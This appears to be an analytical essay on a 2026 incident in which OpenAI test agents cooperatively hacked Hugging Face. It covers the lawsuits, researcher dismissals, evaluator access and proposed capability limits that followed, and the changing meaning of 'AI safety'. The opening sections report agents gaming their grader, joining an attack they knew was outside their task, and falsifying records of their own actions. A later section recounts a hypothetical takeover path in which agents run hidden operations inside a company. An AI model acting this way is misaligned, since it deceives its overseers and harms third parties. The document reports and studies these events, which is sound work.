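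The agents that cheated had usually received an impossible task by accident. One agent acted as organiser and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others. Others looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the records the investigators evaluated contained small, successful falsifications. Agents often recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined anyway.

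This was the kind of reward hacking that Amodei and colleagues had described with a cleaning robot, but on a scale that nobody had documented before. Their list of five problems did not cover the agents' cooperation, because they had imagined a single robot with a single reward. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that nobody at OpenAI knew about the hacking while it was happening.

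### The law of competition

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together so that safety work could catch up. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes Grok, publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs trace the coordination back to July, when senior employees of several laboratories signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

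The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself. American competition law forbids rivals to agree on restraints of trade, so one issue is whether four public statements on one day amount to an agreement. Another is whether safety could excuse it. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court ruled that competitors cannot defend such a ban by arguing that competition itself is harmful. That precedent is bad for the AI companies, but courts are more tolerant when rivals agree on technical safety standards, and a slowdown that depends on passing safety tests would look more like a standard.

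Amodei had anticipated the problem, and his essay asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the work did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs' lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if profit-making companies controlled its safety through private agreements. By 2026, both supporters and opponents of an agreement among the companies were citing the risk of extinction.

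### Three dismissals

In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The three disagree with the company about the reason.

In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI said that the three researchers who lost their jobs had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that an internal investigation had found a breach of trust going beyond what they had described in public. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. The Wall Street Journal, in an article reprinted as Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, reported that the company suspected the three of leaking information about the internal design of its models to an outside safety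 researcher. Its security staff asked to see their personal phones and found that some of the three had set their messages to that person to disappear.

The researchers say that nobody told them in writing what they had mishandled. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that a manager told him he was fired over how he communicated with METR, though "talking to METR was my job". Balesni, who had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI, denied leaking intellectual property. According to the researchers' letter, reported in Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. All three had warned the company about new designs that might make models more capable but harder to understand.

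Nobody outside has seen the messages, so the company's charge remains untested. Both accounts could be largely true, because they concern the same information. Many current models write out their reasoning in words before they answer, which gives people a chance to notice bad intentions. Whether a new design would remove that chance is a safety question, but to answer it an outside expert needs to know something about the design, which is also among the company's most valuable secrets. The researchers lacked the protection that building laws and a professional body give an engineer who reports a dangerous bridge to an inspector, and had to rely on the company's policies and whatever a general employment or whistleblower law might offer.

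### Evaluators inside the companies

The dismissals came while both companies were deciding how much outsiders should see. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access like that of its own employees, and compared them to the government examiners who work inside large banks. It told its employees to share information with them, except for a few categories, including model designs. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in what METR publishes but cannot veto a report. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

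Anthropic's comparison with banks is partly right, because an examiner who is there every day can notice problems that a visitor with a list of questions would miss. But bank examiners have legal powers, and a bank cannot ask them to leave. The evaluators need the companies' permission, which makes them more like auditors whose client can replace them. The auditor of the energy company Enron was in that position and approved misleading accounts. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board in 2002 to oversee auditors.

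METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, so it avoids the most obvious conflict of interest that accountants face, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the July investigation. It needs access more than money, and Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. They said this affected their judgement about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI set the questions and the dates, allowed them six days on its premises, and limited them to thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

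### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He claims that the company broke the state's law on unfair business practices by misleading the public about its safety practices and letting agents enter other organisations' systems. He also claims that its testing was a public nuisance, an old legal idea that covers harm to a whole community, such as a blocked road or a polluted river. Californian cities and counties had used it against lead paint makers and won a $305 million settlement in 2019.

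Bonta argues like an accident investigator. In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he said, OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he rejected "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems" as an explanation and blamed a culture that puts growth first. OpenAI's spokesman replied that every major laboratory had identified the problem and that the state was singling out one company. This bears on the lawsuit's fairness, but it is a weak defence to the charge itself, since a risk known to every laboratory is easier to foresee.

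The size of the penalty depends on how a court counts violations. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and that OpenAI had told officials about more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents during testing. If each occasion were one violation, a defendant would owe around $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If each user the company misled counted separately, the total could be enormous. Bonta also wants the court to order the company to change how it tests and to surrender any profits from the practices he objects to. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

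Other states had sued OpenAI over a more familiar kind of harm. Florida's case, filed in June, relies on product liability and negligence. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of releasing ChatGPT while knowing that it harmed users. By November at least eight states were suing over chatbots that they say gave dangerous medical advice or encouraged suicide, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Courts have long dealt with products that injure customers, but California is asking them to judge a company for what its product did during a test, without human instruction, to a business that was not a customer.

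### Learning from an incident

Engineers learned from the overdoses at Tyler and Yakima because somebody reconstructed them in detail, published the result and changed the rules. Some of this has begun to happen with AI. OpenAI disclosed the July attack within about ten days of its start, brought in outside investigators the following week, and published its own technical report in August on the same day as METR's. AECL, by comparison, already knew of injured patients when it told hospitals that an overdose was impossible. OpenAI was slower in another case. Its agent entered an Australian government health portal in June, and in September the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the company had taken "way too long" to inform his government.

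METR also wants the practice to become routine. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR asks companies to log such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones. But these researchers lack the legal power that let the NTSB obtain the records of Uber's car. A reader who commented on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* demanded that AI investigators get the same access, by legislation if companies refused.

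California's lawsuit might supply some of this information, since courts can order a company to hand over documents. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the Therac-25 accidents partly from lawsuits. But lawsuits also give companies a reason to look less closely for problems, and many of the incidents in Bonta's complaint are known only because OpenAI reported them. Since 1976, American aviation has dealt with this problem by protecting pilots from some penalties if they promptly report their own unintentional mistakes. AI companies have no such arrangement, and it would be harder to justify for a corporation than for an individual pilot.

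The investigators and the state look for the cause in different places. METR wants to know what "motives" drove the agents and how training produced those motives. Someone trained in Leveson's methods would first ask why the isolation failed, why so many agents received impossible tasks, and why nobody noticed for days. In a comment on Cotra's account of the investigation, a reader asked why OpenAI had not run the test on machines with no connection to anything else. That would have been equivalent to the Therac-20's mechanical lock, which worked whatever the software did. This is good advice for a test, but it does not help with agents that customers want to connect to their email, their accounts and the internet.

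Cotra (2026) draws a much more alarming lesson in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay. She writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She argues that another jump as large as this one, in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, could motivate agents to try very hard to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. She thinks the most capable agents will probably be able to set one up within six months, and that they might then recruit newer models and gradually gain control of the company's work. She adds that these agents made little effort to hide from people and that later ones might try to, so this could be the last clear warning. Several of these steps remain hypothetical. The agents wanted a good score on one test, many of their runs ended within days, and she found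 no sign of a plan to take over anything. Still, before seeing the records she had expected a few separate escapes, and she found organised cooperation among hundreds of agents.

The field now has an accident of its own, a mild one in which nobody died. It is less certain what its members will learn from it. The Therac-25 accidents led to a circuit that shut off the beam. After the July attack, OpenAI promised stronger controls, more isolated test environments and more spending on monitoring, but there is no outside inspector to confirm that these measures work.

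### A limit on ability

OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September for safety work, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed on 22 November that all developers commit not to cross common limits until people can better understand and monitor models. According to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), he expected AI to contribute to fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027 and worried that monitoring would fall behind.

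Eight days later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned this into a broader proposal. They want a limit on how far AI may exceed human ability, which could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards are adequate. The proposal extends a company safety framework to the whole industry, and it goes further in one respect, because Altman and Brockman think that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if people could no longer understand it. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* quotes their statement that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up that control. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reprints an X post in which Altman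 admitted that this was not a natural position for him.

Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage piece by piece, and before each piece it assigns a probability to every possibility. Multiplying the probabilities it gave to the pieces that actually came next gives P, the probability of the whole passage. If the passage has N pieces, then

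perplexity = (1/P)^(1/N)

A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it were guessing at random among four options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity.

Perplexity depends on how a company splits up the text. Suppose one model splits a passage into 100 pieces and gives each a probability of 1/4. Another splits the same passage into 200 shorter pieces and gives the whole passage the same probability. The first has a perplexity of 4 and the second a perplexity of 2, although they predict the passage equally well. Companies could correct for this by counting letters instead of pieces, but they would also have to agree on which texts to use and make sure that no model had seen them in training. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*,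 Pachocki himself conceded that the measure is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning.

Diario TI also notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that did not. Amodei had published a different plan a few hours earlier. He wants a law that lets public agencies or licensed testers block the training or release of a model, and that makes companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Anthropic had itself delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei's plan addresses the September lawsuit and OpenAI's does not, because companies that obey a law do not need an agreement with one another. His plan depends on Congress passing such a law and on other countries, especially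 China, doing something similar.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December to the choice of perplexity as the measure. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought that using it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. If he is right, a limit meant to keep models controllable would encourage the kind of training that made the later versions of o3 more inclined to try to satisfy their grader.

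## How has the meaning of "safety" changed?

AI safety began under the name "Friendly AI". Yudkowsky's institute published its "Guidelines on Friendly AI" in June 2001, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Researchers have since called the subject AI safety, alignment and existential safety, and the British government now prefers "security". The subject's scope changed with each name, which affected which problems counted and whose advice people sought.

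### Friendly AI and AI safety

"Friendly" described a machine with a benevolent character, but the word did not help an institute that wanted scientists' respect. In *Some alternatives to "Friendly AI"* (2014), the institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, worried that it sounded whimsical, as if his colleagues were building C-3PO from *Star Wars*. He considered "AGI safety" instead, because he thought it was easier to interpret and because governments like to say that they fund work that keeps the public safe. A friend feared that AI researchers would take the term as an accusation that their own work was unsafe, but Muehlhauser had never met that reaction.

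AI researchers were already using the word "safe" in 1994, when Weld and Etzioni asked how to make software agents safe. In his 2011 conference paper *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*, Yampolskiy called for intelligent systems that could prove they were safe even while improving themselves. Lifeboat Foundation's *2025 Guardian Award Winner coined the term "AI safety"* credits him with inventing the phrase, though Yudkowsky's institute had listed developing a safe AI among its purposes by 2007. In an interview with Yampolskiy, the institute, now called MIRI, quoted his 2013 argument that machines should be "inherently safe and law abiding" instead of debating right and wrong.

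David Krueger, later a research director at Britain's AI Safety Institute, says that people worried about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 and widened their subject to include things like stopping self-driving cars from crashing, in order to make it legitimate. Documents from the time support part of this. Muehlhauser plainly wanted a respectable name, but "AGI safety" would not have covered self-driving cars. The Future of Life Institute used "AI safety" for its 2015 grants, some of which funded work on legal liability and autonomous weapons. Amodei and colleagues, whose 2016 paper Krueger gives as his example, wrote that accidents of this sort arise in "almost any engineering discipline". They also limited the subject, listing fairness, privacy and security as separate concerns that they supported but did not discuss.

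None of these documents mentions a plan to win legitimacy by including car crashes, and the evidence for that motive comes from people's memories. In the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a 2020 interview, the Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch said that people who cared about extinction had used "AI safety" as a euphemism for preventing it. He had often heard colleagues say that navigation for self-driving cars "is not really AI safety". Critch had just written a long paper with Krueger, so he is not an independent witness, but he was speaking much closer to the events. If he is right, the broad meaning was mainly for outsiders, and many insiders kept the narrow one.

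In *Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger describes how AI researchers went from active hostility toward AI safety to accepting it, perhaps grudgingly, as a legitimate topic. Deep learning was also improving quickly in those years, so the name "AI safety" cannot fully explain the change.

### Alignment

"Alignment" started as the name of a single technical problem. *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety?*, a LessWrong discussion, traces the term to "the value alignment problem" in a November 2014 essay by Stuart Russell. Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015. Christiano's blog, which he had first called "AI Control", had become "AI Alignment" by 2018, the year the Alignment Forum opened.

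Language models then loosened the meaning of "alignment". *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, also by Krueger, explains that OpenAI's GPT-3 only predicted text and did not follow instructions. To get the French for "apple", a user had to type a list of other fruits with their translations and let the model continue it. Further training made the model act as if it wanted to help, and engineers began to use "alignment" for getting a model to do what they want. Krueger objects that a model can also fail because it lacks the ability, whatever it is trying to do.

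Krueger thinks that the loose use of "aligned" makes AI look safer than it is. A developer who calls a model aligned may only mean that it seems so, without any proof, or that it does what its user intends. Doing what the user intends is enough for a translation program, but an agent that acts on its own judgement would also need to share its user's values, which is much harder to achieve. "Alignment" and "safety" have also swapped associations. In 2021 Krueger described "alignment" as the term more specific to extinction, but a researcher has since told him that he works only on alignment and has nothing to do with the crazy safety people. *Don't call it AI alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes going back to "AI safety", arguing that keeping people in control matters more than having machines share their values.

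### Existential safety and security

Critch and Krueger put "existential safety" in the title of their 2020 paper so that nobody would confuse their subject with preventing car crashes. Critch argued that "safety" usually refers to acute harm at a particular place and time, whereas a society might destroy itself over years through the combined effects of many companies and machines.

Critch, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), showed how demanding safety becomes at that scale. Suppose that AI systems perform some operation a million times, and that any one of them could cause a catastrophe. If the chances are independent, being just 55 per cent sure of avoiding catastrophe requires each operation to be about 99.99994 per cent safe, because

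0.9999994^1,000,000 ≈ 0.55

Critch then scored areas of research out of ten for how much they help to prevent extinction. Learning people's preferences (which is close to the centre of alignment) got 1, fairness got 6 and accountability got 8. He called the scores entirely subjective. He argued that companies will pay for much of the work on reliability anyway because they need it to sell products. Researchers who show that fairness or accountability is achievable make it harder for companies to dismiss public demands as impossible, which helps to establish that society can set rules for AI. Although Critch had separated existential safety from the rest, he concluded that some work by ethics researchers did more for it than much of the work by alignment researchers.

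The new name reached institutions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) covers research into the most probable ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and also includes arguments that existing lists of technical problems are misguided.

The British government introduced "security" when it put the word in its institute's name in 2025. A year earlier, Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, by the journalist Reed Albergotti, had warned against making the same people responsible for preventing nuclear disaster and for the ethnic diversity of generated images. He expected the combination to draw them into "toxic political discourse". Krueger thinks something like this happened, and that politicians and technology companies used the association with "wokeness" to dismiss worries about unemployment and extinction too.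 "Security" suits cyberattacks and weapons, where somebody intends harm, but it fits poorly with bias or with a machine that escapes control without any human enemy.

### What engineers mean by safety

Safety engineers had a definition of safety long before this argument. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) gives the dominant version, in which a safe system is free from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Since engineers can seldom remove all risk, people have to judge how much to accept, and the answer differs between industries. The judgement applies only to a stated context of use. A circular saw with a guard may be acceptably safe in a workshop but not in a nursery. International standards for electronic systems and cars use this definition.

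Fearnley and Habli, of the University of York, argue that "safety" in AI has undergone "concept creep", a term the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced in 2016 for the gradual expansion of ideas about harm. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a stronger child. It spread sideways to new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague at work, and downwards to milder ones, such as a single unintended slight. Fearnley and Habli say "safety" has similarly spread sideways to systemic injustice and human extinction, and downwards from death, injury and trauma to anxiety, loneliness and too much reliance on a chatbot.

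They think this has both benefits and costs, and decline to say whether the change is progress overall. One benefit is that developers have to look for more of the ways in which a system can hurt people. Another is that if "safety" can mean many things, the writer of a safety case has to say which harms it covers and for whom. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry over sixty years ago.

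The main problem with the broader meaning is that "safety" now covers too much. After the Bletchley summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched the word to "pretty much all values under the sun". Albergotti compared this to asking the American agency that prevents workplace injuries to also deal with discrimination and retrain workers who lose their jobs. The vagueness also helps companies present ordinary improvements in ability as advances in safety.

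Fearnley and Habli describe well what an engineer hears when AI researchers talk about safety, but their history is less convincing. They attribute the term's expansion to advances in AI. This plausibly explains why safety came to include concerns about chatbots and loneliness, but not why it included extinction. Good wrote about extermination in 1959, and Yudkowsky's institute feared extinction long before anyone had built a capable language model. The wider use of "safety" in AI around 2015 mostly added ordinary accidents, which safety engineers had always studied. Alondra Nelson, a professor and former White House adviser, makes a related objection in Semafor, saying that AI safety has always included a hodgepodge of issues and that some people now want to narrow it.

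Extinction also differs from the other additions because it is plainly a harm to human health. Safety engineers find it hard to deal with because nobody can estimate its likelihood well enough to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

### The review of 383 papers

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025) used published research to argue that AI safety is mostly a continuation of older engineering. The paper objected to presenting the field as a project about extinction, arguing that this shuts out researchers with other motives, misleads the public, and makes people who doubt extinction risk resist safety measures in general.

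In November 2023 they searched two large databases of academic papers. A paper had to mention AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and some stage in a system's life, such as design, training, operation or deletion. The search found 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential ones added 117. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh removed papers that were not mainly about AI, did not present safe AI as a motive or applied only to one narrow use. This left 383, which they sorted by the type of risk. From most to least common, the types were:

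1. noise and outliers, such as mislabelled examples that spoil a program's training
2. lack of monitoring, including models whose workings nobody can inspect
3. misspecification, where developers misunderstand what a system is for
4. lack of control, including goals that do not match people's preferences
5. unsafe exploration
6. adversarial attacks, such as an image that somebody alters to fool a classifier
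7. changing conditions, or distributional shift
8. undesirable behaviour, including machines that resist correction

The few papers directly about existential risk were in the last and smallest group. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also mapped which words appeared together, and found clusters around people and society, safe reinforcement learning, classification, and attacks and defences. They compare the work on reinforcement learning to control theory and the work on classification to reliability engineering.

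The review found a lot of this work, but its search method made that result likely. Statisticians call a method "robust" if it works despite bad data, so a search for that word will find many papers on noise and outliers. The review also left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge. Their figures describe research that presents safe AI as a motive, which may not reflect the work of people who call themselves AI safety researchers.

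### The case for a broad field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini reach a similar conclusion by asking which definition would be most useful. They want one that explains why the field's typical projects belong together and helps to reduce harm. They compare the broad Safety Conception and the narrow Catastrophic Conception with a third, the Engineering Conception, which counts only work that uses safety engineering methods as AI safety.

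They point out that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models and applies to small harms as well as large ones. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in the text it learned from. The Catastrophic Conception separates these two problems. The Engineering Conception leaves out Bostrom's arguments about what a superintelligent machine would want, as well as many proposals for regulation.

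To compare how well the definitions reduce harm, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, one for each definition. The community that follows the Safety Conception funds projects solely by how much harm it expects them to prevent, while the other two rule out some projects in advance. They conclude that the first community would prevent the most harm. They add that if work on catastrophe is the most valuable, it will still receive the most funding in that community, though they suspect other work is more valuable.

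This comparison is a little too easy, because a community that always picks the best projects will beat one that faces restrictions. Real funders cannot measure how much harm a project will prevent, as Carlsmith's and Beckstead's different estimates of the same danger showed. A broad definition lets a study of biased hiring compete for funding, but does not help a funder weigh it against a study of biological weapons. It is easier to defend their practical proposals that researchers on both kinds of harm should publish in the same places and that AI companies should stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

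### Three cases

Applying the definitions to particular harms shows what each one includes:

| Definition | Biased hiring tool | Chatbot that deepens a delusion | Model that helps to design a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety science | No | Yes, if the injury is severe | Yes |
| Catastrophic Conception | No | No | Yes, if the weapon could kill very many people |
| Engineering Conception | Only work that uses engineering methods | Only work that uses engineering methods | Only work that uses engineering methods |
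| Safety Conception | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Safety science covers only damage to health and property, so an employer could call a hiring program safe even if it illegally ranked women below equally qualified men. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, instead classed discriminatory hiring programs as accidental harms, alongside self-driving car crashes. This classification gives fairness researchers a claim to safety funding and a place on government panels. But safety engineers ask how much risk is acceptable in return for the benefits, and that question is awkward to apply to a right to equal treatment.

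Even the Safety Conception leaves out part of what a rejected applicant needs. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that work on accountability mainly aims at justice for people AI has already harmed, so it is not primarily safety research. Giving her a way to get an explanation and appeal the decision would therefore count as safety work only if it also prevented future harm.

In the second case, a man tells a chatbot that his neighbours are spying on him. It agrees and suggests how they might be doing it, and he becomes so ill that he needs hospital treatment. Safety science already covers severe psychological injury, so including this case doesn't require concept creep. If he only grows more anxious and stops seeing friends, the case falls only under the broader meaning of safety. The threshold for psychological harm affects whether psychiatrists help design safety tests and whether a company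 has to record the conversation as an incident. If the threshold is very low, a test that counts every bad mood could hide the few dangerous conversations among thousands of trivial ones.

If alignment means doing what the user wants, the chatbot may be aligned with the man, and a model that helped a terrorist design a weapon would be aligned too. Calling either one misaligned requires deciding that other people's goals count as well as the user's.

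Weapons are the easiest case to include, since deaths count as harm under any definition and "security" covers weapons too. Specialists in weapons and intelligence therefore keep their standing whichever term is current. The narrower terms do exclude some useful knowledge, since researchers who study how models learn to produce hate speech may also know how to remove instructions for making a bomb.

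Unlike the other definitions, safety science requires a stated use, because an engineer can judge a risk only for a particular use. An engineer cannot assess a model's weapons risk, for example, until the developer has decided whether the model is for a few licensed laboratories or for anyone with an internet connection. The safety assessment depends on that decision, even though a developer might call it a matter of governance and not of safety, as a reader did with unemployment caused by AI in an objection published by Transformer.
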